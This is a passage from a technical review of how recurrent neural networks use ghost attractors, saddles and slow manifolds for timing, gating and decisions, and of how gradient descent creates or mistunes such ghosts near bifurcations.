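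The resting value of r also affects how often noise opens the gate. A gate that rests at r = −0.0018 instead of −0.01 opens for a much weaker input, but noise of strength 10⁻⁴ opens it after about 250 time units on average, compared with 20 million at r = −0.01.

An input that rises gradually gives a different delay, because r keeps growing while the state is in the bottleneck. If r rises by ε per time unit, solving the equation shows that the state escapes about 2.34 ε^(−1/3) time units after r passes zero. For ε = 0.001, that is 23 time units, by which time r has reached 0.023. If r rises a thousand times more slowly, the delay is only ten times longer. Koch and Nandan consider ghosts especially interesting in systems with time-varying inputs, because these systems already operate close to a bifurcation.

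An analysis at zero input misses the ghost in this gate. With I = 0.02, the speed has a minimum at x = 0, where q = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the state moves right. With the input off, q at x = 0 has the same value, but it is now a local maximum and the state moves left. Minimizing q fully from a nearby starting point then leads to one of the fixed points. A search that stops at q = 10⁻⁴ returns x = 0 as a slow point under both conditions, and the two results differ only in the direction of the velocity. The remedy is to repeat the search with each input held at the values it takes during the task, as Sussillo and Barak did for their sine-wave network.

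*Ghost Attractor Networks* (2026) builds this kind of gate into a decoder, a module that generates a sequence from an internal state. It describes the slow part of the motion with a landscape of several basins, which a modulating signal deforms. When the signal crosses a critical value, the current attractor merges with a saddle, and the state drifts through the remaining ghost into a neighboring basin. The proposition assumes that the signal stays at its new value. In the one-variable gate, the state falls back if the signal ends too soon, so the minimum duration matters in any system where the signal is a pulse. The decoder is evidence that a designer can use a ghost as a switch, but not that training produces one.

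### Gates built on saddles

Sussillo and Barak use saddles to explain how their three-bit flip-flop network switches between memories when a pulse arrives. Each of the network's eight memories has three neighbors that differ from it by one bit, which makes twelve neighboring pairs and 24 possible transitions. The network has sixteen saddles with one unstable direction, four more than the number of neighboring pairs, whereas networks designed to store eight patterns have no redundant saddles.

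Sussillo and Barak chose the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) for their experiment with gradually stronger pulses. The pulse moves the state mainly along directions outside the three principal components that capture most of the activity, so they had to plot the input direction separately to see the state approach the saddle and finally cross to the new memory.

This experiment shows that the saddle marks the border between returning and switching, but not what happens to the old memory while the pulse is on. The memory might merge with a saddle and leave a ghost, as in the one-variable gate. Or it might survive but move to the far side of the border that exists at zero input, so that the state follows it across. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because strengthening a pulse of fixed length brings the state closer to the saddle in both cases, and Sussillo and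 Barak searched for fixed points only without the pulse.

Varying the pulse duration would distinguish the two explanations. If the old memory vanishes, the shortest effective pulse grows as the inverse square root of the excess over the threshold strength. If the memory only moves, the state approaches the new position exponentially, and the shortest effective pulse grows as the logarithm of the inverse excess. For the gate above, a pulse 1 percent over threshold must last 294 time units, and one 0.01 percent over must last about 3,100. If the memory only moved, and attracted at the same rate as the gate's resting point, the durations would be about 23 and 46.

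*Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2018) describes switching as movement on a directed graph. The graph has a node for each stable fixed point and an edge wherever a small push can move the state from one to another. The paper tests this description on a two-bit flip-flop task in echo state networks, whose recurrent weights start out random. Training adjusts only the output, which feeds back into the network. The task has four output states and five possible inputs (four pulses or none), so there are twenty combinations, eight of which change the output.

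An edge's excitability threshold is the size of the push it requires. An algorithm extracts the graph from a recorded trajectory, and Ceni and colleagues use the graph to explain the network's errors and judge how much noise the network can withstand. They also report that the network occasionally uses extra dimensions to switch, which agrees with the hidden pulse direction in Sussillo and Barak's network. Because the nodes are stable, such a gate can hold its state indefinitely without a slow region.

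A gate can also lead from one oscillation to another. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, a 100-millisecond pulse selects the rhythm that the network must then maintain without input. In one run, switching from the beta rhythm to the faster gamma rhythm moved the network's average activity, including that of neurons that hardly oscillated, from near one unstable fixed point to near another.

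Once the gate is open, a state near a saddle can leave in either of two directions, so the same saddle can separate two answers. An ordinary ghost has one exit, so it can only determine when the state leaves. Koch and colleagues found that noise shortens a saddle's delays and makes them more variable. This sensitivity is a disadvantage in a timer but unavoidable in a decision, where small differences must lead to different outcomes.

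### Ghosts in cue discrimination and match-to-sample

Dinc and colleagues trained networks on two tasks that combine a wait with a memory. Rank-one networks failed to learn either task in practice, so the team used 100-unit networks of rank two. Without input, the weights of such a network create dynamics in only two variables, and a single two-dimensional plot shows every place where the state can slow down.

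In delayed cue discrimination, the cue lasted 10 milliseconds, and the delay and response lasted 50 milliseconds each. The network first acquired two attractors, one for each answer. It could then distinguish the cues, but it answered immediately because the state moved straight to the attractor that produced the output. After a second abrupt drop in the loss, a ghost appeared on the way to each attractor. The state now lingered near the ghost for its cue and reached the attractor in time for the response. Further training adjusted the speed at the ghosts and eventually produced extended slow regions.

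Attractors therefore have a different role here than in the flip-flop network, where an attractor is the memory and the output shows it continuously. In cue discrimination, the output has to stay near zero during the delay, so the attractors represent the responses, and the ghost that the state is passing encodes the cue.

The match-to-sample network received two 30-millisecond cues separated by an 80-millisecond delay. For much of training, it responded the same way to all cues, although ghosts had already appeared. In the final network, the plane contained several cycles, with ghosts on and around them. After the first cue, the state lingered near a ghost. The second cue then either pushed it onto a larger cycle, where the output became positive, or left it on a smaller one, where the output stayed at zero.

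This mechanism is a gate in the sense that the second cue determines where the state goes next. But the state drifts through the bottleneck even without the cue. If the cue came much later than in training, the state would already have left the bottleneck, and the same push would act on it in a different part of state space. A gate based on an attractor doesn't have this time limit, because the attractor holds the state until the cue arrives. Testing the trained network with later second cues would show how much it depends on the delay used in training.

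Dinc and colleagues found more mixed results in networks without a rank restriction. They could not draw the whole state space, so they searched for speed minima, with all inputs set to zero because the cues are brief. This search could find only ghosts that exist without input, not those that only a cue creates.

In the full-rank network for cue discrimination, two fixed points emerged early in training and allowed the network to separate the cues. The search then found a ghost at epochs 1,001 and 3,001 that slowed the trajectories for only one of the cues. In the match-to-sample network, which had a 150-millisecond delay, a ghost first delayed the response equally on all trials. After a phase with a slow point that could repel nearby states, the network gained fixed points. In the final solution, these fixed points and the ghost together held the state until the second cue.

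The delays in these networks are short for a theory of slow passage. If a ghost supplied the whole 50-millisecond delay (five time constants) and the state crossed its full bottleneck, r would be π²/25, or about 0.4, and the state would start to leave almost as fast as a single unit's activity decays. For the 150-millisecond delay, r would be about 0.04. The ghosts funnel the trajectories in all these networks, but the inverse square root law can only roughly predict their timing.

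The evidence also comes from few networks. Dinc and colleagues show four networks in detail, one for each combination of task and weight matrix type, and call the two full-rank ones representative. They provide training videos for several random initializations but do not count how many networks use a ghost. In larger experiments, they varied the learning rate, the rank and the confidence of the output and measured whether training succeeded, but they did not alter a ghost in a trained network.

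A ghost that appears at the same time as correct timing is probably involved in it, especially in the rank-two networks, where the plane shows the full dynamics. A direct test would change the speed at one ghost and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The full-rank cue-discrimination network has a built-in control, because only one of its cues sends the network through the ghost. A bias shift that doubles the time in the bottleneck should delay the response to that cue and barely affect the timing of the response to the other. If both responses shift equally, the bias has affected something that the two paths share.

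The rhythm-switching study includes a causal test of this kind on neurons instead of slow regions. The team suspected that neurons with short time constants produce the fast rhythms. In all 20 trained networks, they froze selected neurons at their average activity, which removed their oscillation but preserved their steady effect on other neurons. Freezing the fastest 10 percent reduced the median power of the beta and gamma rhythms to zero. Freezing the slowest 10 percent left 79 percent of the beta power and 96 percent of the gamma power. Silencing the slow neurons did weaken the fast rhythms, because it also changed the average activity that supported those rhythms. A test on a ghost needs the same care, since a bias shift can also move the fixed points and the paths that lead to the ghost.

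### Accumulating evidence near a saddle

In the tasks so far, the cue immediately determines the answer. Perceptual decisions often depend on weak, noisy evidence that the brain has to average over time, as when a monkey judges which way a cloud of flickering dots is moving. The effect of an input on a neuron or synapse fades in much less time than such a decision takes.

Wang proposed a network of spiking neurons that integrates evidence over several hundred milliseconds to more than a second, even though the synapses that carry its excitation have time scales under 100 milliseconds. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* describes the network as two populations, one for each answer, that excite themselves and inhibit each other through a shared pool of inhibitory neurons.

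Wong and Wang (2006) reduced this model to two variables. According to *Neural dynamics implement a flexible decision bound with a fixed firing rate*, they found an attractor for each answer and a saddle between them, and calculated that motion near the saddle is slow enough to account for the long integration. *Neural dynamics of the speed-accuracy trade-off* (Standage, Wang and Blohm, 2014) describes the course of a decision in such a model. When the evidence starts, the state moves toward the saddle along its incoming direction, then leaves along the outgoing direction toward one of the attractors, where one population fires strongly and the other weakly.

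The pair of mutually inhibiting units that served as a memory shows why slow departure from a saddle improves a decision. Let y be the difference between the two activities and b the difference between their inputs, which represents the evidence. While both units are active,

dy/dt = λy + b, with λ = w − 1

where w is the strength of the inhibition. For w above 1, the midpoint y = 0 is a saddle when the evidence is balanced, and λ is the rate at which the state leaves it. Evidence that arrives at time s influences y at time T in proportion to e^(λ(T−s)), so early evidence counts more than late evidence. If the noise is independent from moment to moment, the decision is as accurate as a perfect average over an effective time of

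(2/λ) tanh(λT/2)

This is close to T when λ is small, and it never exceeds 2/λ. Suppose the evidence lasts 50 time constants and a perfect average would be right on 92 percent of trials. Ignoring the limits on how far y can grow, the results are:

| w | λ | Weight of the first evidence relative to the last | Effective time | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 92% |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 49 | 92% |
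| 1.1 | 0.1 | 148 | 20 | 81% |
| 2 | 1 | above 10²¹ | 2 | 61% |

The saddle has to be slow, but it doesn't need the precision of a long-term memory. If the synaptic time constant is 100 milliseconds and a decision takes one second, T is 10 time constants. With λ = 0.1, the effective time is still 9.2, so a deviation of 0.1 from the perfect weight hardly matters. The single linear memory unit tolerated a deviation of only about 0.003.

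With a larger λ, the network reaches a decision sooner but on less evidence, so speed trades off against accuracy. *Neural dynamics implement a flexible decision bound with a fixed firing rate* argues that an input common to both populations controls this trade-off. Such an input can change λ by moving the neurons to a steeper or flatter part of their response curve, as a steady input can change the speed of a timer.

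Roxin and Ledberg (2008), in *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making*, showed that winner-take-all networks, not only this toy pair, can generally be reduced to a nonlinear diffusion equation for one variable, which combines a flow with random kicks. The equation predicts how accuracy and reaction time depend on the inputs, and it fits behavioral data very well. Carrillo, Cordier and colleagues (2013), in *Complexity Reduction of Rate-Equations Models for Two-Choice Decision-Making*, used the separation between fast and slow motion to derive a reduction that holds across the whole state space instead of only near the resting state. The accuracy and reaction times it predicts agree with those of the earlier local approach.

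### When evidence removes the wrong answer

The slow motion near the saddle is different from slow passage through a ghost, because the saddle is a true fixed point when the evidence is balanced. Ghosts enter when the evidence is strong. A simple smooth equation with two attractors is

dy/dt = b + λy − y³

With λ = 0.1 and balanced evidence, the attractors are at ±0.316 and the saddle is at 0. Evidence for the positive answer moves the saddle toward the negative attractor. At b = 2(λ/3)^(3/2), or about 0.0122, the saddle and the negative attractor merge in a saddle-node bifurcation, and above that value only the positive attractor remains.

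The ghost lies at y = −0.18, where it hardly affects a new decision, because the state starts near zero and moves away from it. It matters when the state has already settled on the negative answer and the evidence reverses. Evidence of 0.012 never changes the decision without noise. Evidence of 0.015 brings the state back to the midpoint after about 59 time units, and evidence of 0.03 after about 15. A change of mind in this model thus works like the gate in the one-variable example, with the opposing evidence as the input that opens it.

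### Slow manifolds and decisions in trained networks

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) re-examines a well-known network trained to make context-dependent decisions. The 100-unit network receives two streams of evidence and a context cue, and its output must take the sign of the stream that the cue selects. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues originally explained the network by a line attractor made of slow points, along which the relevant evidence pushes the state.

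Marraffa and colleagues object that such slow points depend on a subjective speed threshold and that linear approximations are valid near fixed points but not near slow points. The errors of Sussillo and Barak's chain of linear systems partly support the second objection. Instead of collecting slow points, Marraffa and colleagues start from a fixed point and compute a spectral submanifold, a curved line or surface that continues the fixed point's slowest directions beyond the region where the linear approximation holds. On a one-dimensional manifold, the network's motion follows a polynomial equation in one variable. While the evidence input was on, a fifth-order polynomial reproduced the full network's trajectories with a normalized error of about 0.03.

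With the evidence off, the network had a stable fixed point near the state where trials start, with one slow direction. The slow points of the original analysis lie along that direction, and the motion there is slow because the state is approaching the fixed point. With the evidence on, the network had an unstable fixed point and two stable ones, one for each answer. The evidence shifts the unstable point along the manifold, which changes the sizes of the two basins, and the starting state falls into the basin of the correct answer. At one evidence strength, the input's direct push along the manifold pointed toward the wrong answer without causing an error.

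The fixed points in the two conditions suggest a bifurcation between them. As the evidence grows, fixed points must merge or appear for the stable point near the start to give way to an unstable point between two stable ones. If the two answer attractors already exist without evidence, there must be an unstable point on each side of the central attractor. Evidence would then make the central attractor merge with one of these unstable points, and the sign of the evidence would determine which one remains. Marraffa and colleagues do find a different unstable point for each sign. If the points merge this way, weak evidence would leave a ghost near the starting state, and the decision would begin with a slow passage whose duration depends on the strength of the evidence.

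Confirming this would require tracking the speed along the manifold while raising the evidence from zero in small steps. The manifold's shape changes smoothly over the whole range, so it would not reveal such a merger. The method also has to start from a known fixed point, so an analyst could not use it on a system that has only a ghost.

Slow accumulation followed by fast commitment also appears in spiking networks. In *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, trajectories for different strengths of evidence separated slowly and then moved quickly to one of two states, even with considerable noise. Each state lasted through the response period and then disappeared, so they were not permanent attractors. They could be ghosts, or attractors that a later change in the slow variables removed, and projections of trajectories onto a few principal components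 are not enough to tell which.

*What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) reviews recordings from the rat anterior cingulate cortex during tasks that combine memory for several items with decisions. The trajectory of population activity slowed considerably when the animals reached decision points, and the review describes this as consistent with a chain of ghosts. A chain of saddles, or a steady input while the animal hesitates, would also slow the trajectory at these points. Comparing pauses in quieter and noisier activity could help distinguish ghosts from saddles, because noise shortens pauses at saddles much more than at ghosts.

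## How training creates and mistunes a ghost

A ghost delays the state by the right amount only if r has almost exactly the right value, and training has to find that value. The standard training method, gradient descent, computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. To study how gradient descent tunes a ghost, Dinc and colleagues trained the smallest system that has one, the normal form dx/dt = r + x², with r as its only adjustable parameter.

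### The loss of a one-parameter timer

The state starts at x = 0, and the task is delayed activation with two equal periods. The output should be 0 for a time T and then 1 for another T. It switches from 0 to 1 when x passes a threshold. If the threshold is very high and the switch is sharp, this happens at the escape time, π/(2√r). The loss is the squared error summed over the trial. Since the output and the target are always 0 or 1, the loss equals the length of time for which the output is wrong:

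L(r) = |T − π/(2√r)| for r > r*/4
L(r) = T for r ≤ r*/4

The loss is zero at r* = π²/(4T²), where the escape takes exactly T. For greater r the output switches too early, and for r between r*/4 and r* it switches too late. Below r*/4 the escape would take longer than the whole trial, so the output stays at 0 and the loss is T regardless of r. This flat region includes small positive r, where the state passes through the ghost too slowly, and all negative r, where the state settles at a fixed point.

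Above r* the slope of the loss is π/(4r^(3/2)), and between r*/4 and r* it has the same size but is negative. For T = 100, where r* is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, the values are:

| r | Escape time | Loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 r* | 32 | 68 | 6,400 |
| 4 r* | 50 | 50 | 25,000 |
| just above r* | 100 | 0 | 203,000 |
| just below r* | 100 | 0 | −203,000 |
| r*/2 | 141 | 41 | −573,000 |
| just above r*/4 | 200 | 100 | −1,620,000 |
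| below r*/4 | over 200, or never | 100 | 0 |

Learning looks sudden because the loss slope steepens as r approaches r*. If r starts at 10 r* and the learning rate is 10⁻¹⁰, r takes about 1,270 updates to fall to 5 r*, another 245 to reach 2 r*, and only 23 more to reach r*. Over these three stages, the loss falls from 68 to 55, then to 29, then to zero. In the simulation that Dinc and colleagues ran with these settings, the loss dropped abruptly around update 1,500. No bifurcation accompanied the drop, since r stayed positive throughout.

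### The critical learning rate

The slope doesn't shrink near the optimum, so r never settles there. At a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, each update near r* changes r by about 8 percent, and the escape time keeps jumping between too early and too late by up to about 4 time units. A larger step can do lasting damage. Just above r*, one update lowers r by α · 2T³/π², where α is the learning rate. If this covers three quarters of r*, r lands at r*/4, the slope there is zero, and learning stops. The critical learning rate is therefore

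α* = (3π⁴/32) T⁻⁵

At T = 100 the critical learning rate is about 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dinc and colleagues ran ten simulations at each of several learning rates and found that learning failed at rates of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and above. If the loss is an average over time, the slope is smaller by a factor of T and the critical rate is proportional to T⁻⁴, so doubling the wait requires a learning rate sixteen times lower.

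Learning can fail in this model without a bifurcation. A step makes r negative only if it is larger than r*, which requires a learning rate more than a third above the critical one. At rates in between, r ends up positive but below r*/4. The system still has a ghost and no fixed point, and it would respond if the trial lasted longer.

The margin also depends on the length of the response period. The flat region begins 75 percent below r* when the response lasts as long as the wait, but 17 percent below r* when it lasts only a tenth as long. The shorter response also lowers the critical learning rate by more than three quarters.

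Common refinements of gradient descent don't necessarily help. Dinc and colleagues argue that momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, can push r past the optimum and into the flat region. Adaptive methods enlarge the steps where gradients have been small, so their steps are too large by the time r reaches r*.

### Why the escape time is so sensitive

The loss is so steep because the escape time depends steeply on r. Raising r by a small δ adds δ to the speed of the state at every moment. While the state moves at speed v, this brings the escape forward by δ/v per unit of time. In the bottleneck v is close to r, and if it stayed at r for the whole wait T, the escape would come about δT/r earlier. The exact shift is half of that because the state speeds up toward the end. Since r is proportional to 1/T², the shift for a given δ grows as T³, so long waits require a precise r.

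Gradients also vanish when units saturate, but for a different reason. At a total input of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so a change passing through five such steps shrinks by a factor of about ten billion. The weights then have almost no effect on later activity. In the flat region of the timer, by contrast, r still has a strong effect on the state. At r*/4, the escape time is eight times as sensitive to r as it is at the optimum, but the escape happens after the trial has ended, so it doesn't affect the loss.

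Dinc and colleagues checked this difference in a full-rank network that stalled while learning match-to-sample at a learning rate of about 1.44. Its gradient was practically zero, although most of its firing rates were outside the saturated range of tanh. Replacing tanh with rectified units, the usual fix for saturation, would therefore not address the problem.

The readout does saturate. In networks, the output is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, of c(κ − κ̄), where κ describes the network's state, κ̄ is the threshold and c is the confidence, or steepness. The gradient of the squared error contains the slope of this sigmoid, which at κ = 0 and κ̄ = 1 is about 0.2 for c = 1 and about 0.0005 for c = 10. The flat region is therefore partly a product of the loss function. A cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily, cancels the slope of the sigmoid and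 would leave a gradient that pushes r upward. Dinc and colleagues list alternative loss functions among the questions for future work.

### Ghosts without a merger

Unlike the one-parameter model, which starts with a speed minimum, a network has to create one. Dinc and colleagues tracked this in rank-one networks that had to wait ten time constants. With a low learning rate, the loss dropped abruptly and the gradient grew sharply when a ghost formed. After every epoch (one pass of training), they counted the fixed points for κ between −15 and 15 and always found exactly one. At the start of training, this range covers every possible fixed point, because none can lie further from zero than the sum of the |nᵢ|, which is then about 8.

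The equation for changes of mind in the last section, with the evidence b fixed at 0.015, shows how a ghost can form in this way:

dy/dt = 0.015 + λy − y³

At λ = 0 the state moves steadily toward a single attractor at 0.25, and the speed has no other minimum. For λ above zero, a dip in the speed appears to the left of the origin. At λ = 0.1 the dip is at y = −0.18, where the speed is only 0.003, and the formula gives a passage time of about 80. The equation still has only one fixed point, and two more appear in a saddle-node bifurcation when λ reaches about 0.115.

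The usual description of a ghost as the remnant of a vanished fixed point is therefore misleading for this network. The corresponding fixed points exist at nearby parameter values, but training never passed through those values. For the ghost to be a remnant, training would have had to create a pair of fixed points and then remove it. In the one-parameter model, gradient descent cannot remove such a pair because the loss is flat for negative r.

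After a period of oscillation, the trained network's loss fell further while the curvature β at the ghost increased, which can't happen in the one-parameter model. With greater curvature, the state leaves the neighborhood of the threshold faster, so the output spends less time between 0 and 1.

When Dinc and colleagues raised the learning rate, the same kind of network passed through a saddle-node bifurcation. The state then stayed at negative κ, the output stayed near 0, and the gradient was almost zero. Another network, in which training could also adjust c, got stuck in the same way. In these networks, training failed when it crossed the bifurcation, and the successful solution stopped short of it.

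The formula for the critical learning rate doesn't predict its numerical value in networks, and Dinc and colleagues don't expect it to. By the chain rule, a learning rate α for the weights and biases gives r an effective learning rate of α|∇r|², where ∇r is the gradient of r with respect to those parameters. Their derivation omits the factor |∇r|² when it equates the update of r in a network with the update in the one-parameter model. This factor differs between networks and changes during training. They still found the same overall pattern in rank-one networks, where lower learning rates gave lower final losses and learning failed above a critical rate.

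### More trainable ranks

A full-rank network can change many patterns in its weights at once, and Dinc and colleagues found that this makes training more stable. They trained networks on delayed activation with nine rank limits, from 1 to 100. At a low learning rate, higher-rank networks learned in fewer epochs, and the loss dropped abruptly up to a hundred times sooner at full rank than at rank one. At a high learning rate, the few networks that avoided the flat region had a rank of at least 10. Full-rank networks tolerated learning rates nearly a hundred times higher than rank-one networks, but many still got stuck when the learning rate exceeded their own critical rate.

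Two differences besides rank may contribute to these results. Changing the rank also changes the effective size of the initial weights, as Dinc and colleagues point out. In the comparison of critical rates, the rank-one networks had a fixed confidence of 10, whereas the full-rank networks could adjust their readout. The experiment with nine ranks avoids this second difference because all its networks had the same kind of trainable readout.

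A rank-one network can solve the task, so what a network can represent doesn't fully explain the benefit of higher rank. Dinc and colleagues suggest that the extra directions help during training even if the final solution barely uses them, and that training methods should impose a low rank late or not at all.

### Less confident outputs

The other remedy is to lower the confidence. Dinc and colleagues trained 100 rank-one networks for 6,000 epochs with c = 10 and a learning rate of 0.02. At some point 74 of them learned the task, but 48 ended in the flat region, which the team defined as an accuracy below 0.5 over the last 50 epochs. At least 22 networks must therefore have learned the task and then lost it. The one-parameter formula gives a critical rate of about 0.001 for a wait of ten time constants, so the networks could train with much larger steps than the formula allows.

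The team then lowered the confidence of the 48 stuck networks and continued training. The gradient returned, and the networks relearned the task. This is good evidence that overconfident outputs keep a network stuck, because the intervention changed the readout but not the recurrent weights.

A similar intervention worked less completely in 100 full-rank networks trained on cue discrimination with the Adam optimizer, noise and random starting states. Training could adjust the confidence for the first 10,000 epochs. The team then lowered it and held it fixed, and accuracy rose above that of networks without the intervention, in some cases to a perfect score. When they set the confidence too low, the networks didn't sustain their learning.

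With c = 1 and a threshold of 1, a state resting at κ = 0 produces an output of 0.27 where the target is 0. A steeper readout would bring the output closer to the target but weaken the gradient. In the one-parameter model with T = 100 and a threshold of 10, the best compromise for training was a confidence of about 0.1.

Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, tested a third approach, which changes the optimizer instead of the network. Their network had to settle at one of two fixed points from some starting states and follow a closed orbit from others. Ordinary gradient descent produced large jumps in its loss. They rescaled each update along the few directions in which the network's activity was most sensitive to the weights. Rescaling along three directions made the loss decline smoothly, but rescaling along one did not.

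The one-parameter timer suggests why rescaling helps. If the trainable parameter were the escape time instead of r, the loss would have a slope of magnitude 1 on either side of the optimum, and the critical learning rate would grow with T instead of shrinking. Rescaling the gradient by the sensitivity has the same effect. It would not help a network already in the flat region, where there is no gradient to rescale.

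### Loss jumps and bifurcations

The idea that bifurcations disturb the training of recurrent networks is much older than the ghost model. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, trace it to Doya, who pointed out in 1992 that training can take even a single sigmoid unit through a saddle-node bifurcation. The network's behavior then changes discontinuously, which can make the loss jump or the target unreachable. The later evidence they review is mixed. Rehmer and Kroll observed large gradients at bifurcations, while Ribeiro and colleagues found no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance.

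Eisenmann and colleagues proved that bifurcations can make the loss gradient explode or vanish in networks with rectified units, whose equations are linear within each region of the state space. In one type of bifurcation, a stable fixed point moves off to infinity as an eigenvalue approaches 1, and the gradient grows without limit. A single active unit with the rule z → az + h shows why. Its fixed point is h/(1 − a), and the derivative of the fixed point with respect to a is h/(1 − a)². With h = 1, the derivative is 100 at a = 0.9 and 10,000 at a = 0.99. In another type, a fixed point or cycle collides with the border between two linear regions, and the gradient vanishes. Both results hold for networks of any size, with or without inputs.

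They also built an algorithm, SCYFI, that locates the fixed points and cycles of such networks exactly. They trained a network with two trainable parameters to reproduce a repeating sequence of 16 states. The cliffs in its loss coincided with the bifurcations, and the loss jumped as soon as training crossed one. They then trained a network with 272 parameters on the recorded voltage of a rodent neuron. Its loss jumped several times, and the jump they examined in detail came from a fixed point or cycle escaping to infinity, after which the network lost the spiking behavior it had learned.

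These jumps differ from the drops in the ghost model. In the neuron network, the jump was a sudden loss of ability, whereas Dinc and colleagues explain sudden gains. The networks also have different units. A speed minimum at the corner of a rectified unit doesn't produce the inverse-square-root delay, so the critical learning rate derived above doesn't apply to it. A ghost that forms gradually and a fixed point that escapes to infinity can both cause sudden changes in the loss, and evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

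Even so, the first version of *A ghost mechanism* (2025) treated ghosts and bifurcations as alternatives, claiming that a one-dimensional system can learn abruptly "through ghost points rather than bifurcations". The version that Dinc and colleagues published in *Physical Review X* in 2026 presents ghosts as the source of "a form of abrupt learning", which leaves room for other forms. In their rank-two network for cue discrimination, a bifurcation accompanied the first drop in loss and ghosts accompanied the second.

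*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) adds evidence for bifurcations in a different setting, Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between units that are active together. It attributes both the formation and the abrupt loss of memories to bifurcations. The network lost old memories through the same bifurcations whether it was still learning one task or had switched to another. Hebbian learning doesn't follow the gradient of a loss, so the arguments about learning rates and flat regions don't apply to it.

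Hazelden and Shea-Brown explain why large gradients appear near bifurcations. A disturbance decays slowly there, so the effects of a small weight change accumulate from step to step. In the timer, dividing this accumulated displacement by the tiny speed in the bottleneck gives the T³ sensitivity. They tested the theory in 32-unit networks with five types of bifurcation, including the saddle-node. As each network approached its bifurcation, nearly all of its sensitivity to the weights became concentrated in one direction, or two for the birth of a cycle. An update then changes the activity mainly in that direction, even if the task also requires other changes. In the network that had to learn fixed points and an orbit, the loss for the fixed points dropped around training step 8,800 while the loss for the orbit rose.

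This theory requires a network to be near a bifurcation, but the network need not cross it. A spike in the gradient during a drop in the loss therefore fits both explanations. Hazelden and Shea-Brown themselves warn that changes in a slow manifold can produce the same signs and that a jump in the loss need not mark an isolated bifurcation.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

For a drop in the loss during a delay task, the question is whether training crossed a saddle-node bifurcation or only came close to one. An analyst can save the weights after every update around the drop and compare what the two possibilities predict:

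| Observation | Training crossed a saddle-node | Training only approached one |
|---|---|---|
| number of fixed points before and after the drop | differs by two | the same |
| lowest speed in the slow region, update by update | reaches zero | stays above zero |
| r at the drop when the trained delay doubles | near zero for both delays | falls to about a quarter |

Counting fixed points is reliable in networks of rank one or two, where an analyst can inspect the whole space. In full-rank networks, a search that minimizes q can miss some, and one missed saddle would reverse the conclusion. SCYFI is less prone to this problem, but its search is also heuristic and it works only for rectified units. Training a rectified network on delayed activation and running SCYFI at every update would show whether timing can improve suddenly without any change in the network's fixed points and cycles. Eisenmann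 and colleagues showed that jumps coincide with bifurcations, but they did not count the jumps that occur without one.

The analyst can trace the trained network's ghost without a complete count by following the speed minimum backward through the drop, one update at a time, as Haviv and colleagues did for memories. If q reaches 0 on the way, the ghost was once a fixed point. The analyst also has to check r, because q may reach 0 between two saved updates.

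Doubling the delay tests what determines when the loss drops. In the ghost model, the loss drops when the passage time becomes comparable to the delay, so the value of r at the drop depends on the task, whereas a bifurcation occurs at r = 0 for every delay. The test requires several networks per delay because random starting weights also affect when the loss drops.

The simplest test for a network that has stopped learning is to extend the trial. If the output eventually switches to 1, the network has a ghost that is too slow, and the learning rate was large enough to reach the flat region but not the bifurcation. If the state comes to rest and the output stays at 0, training has probably created an attractor. Testing all 48 stuck rank-one networks this way would show how often learning fails before the bifurcation, which the one-parameter model predicts for only a narrow range of learning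 rates.
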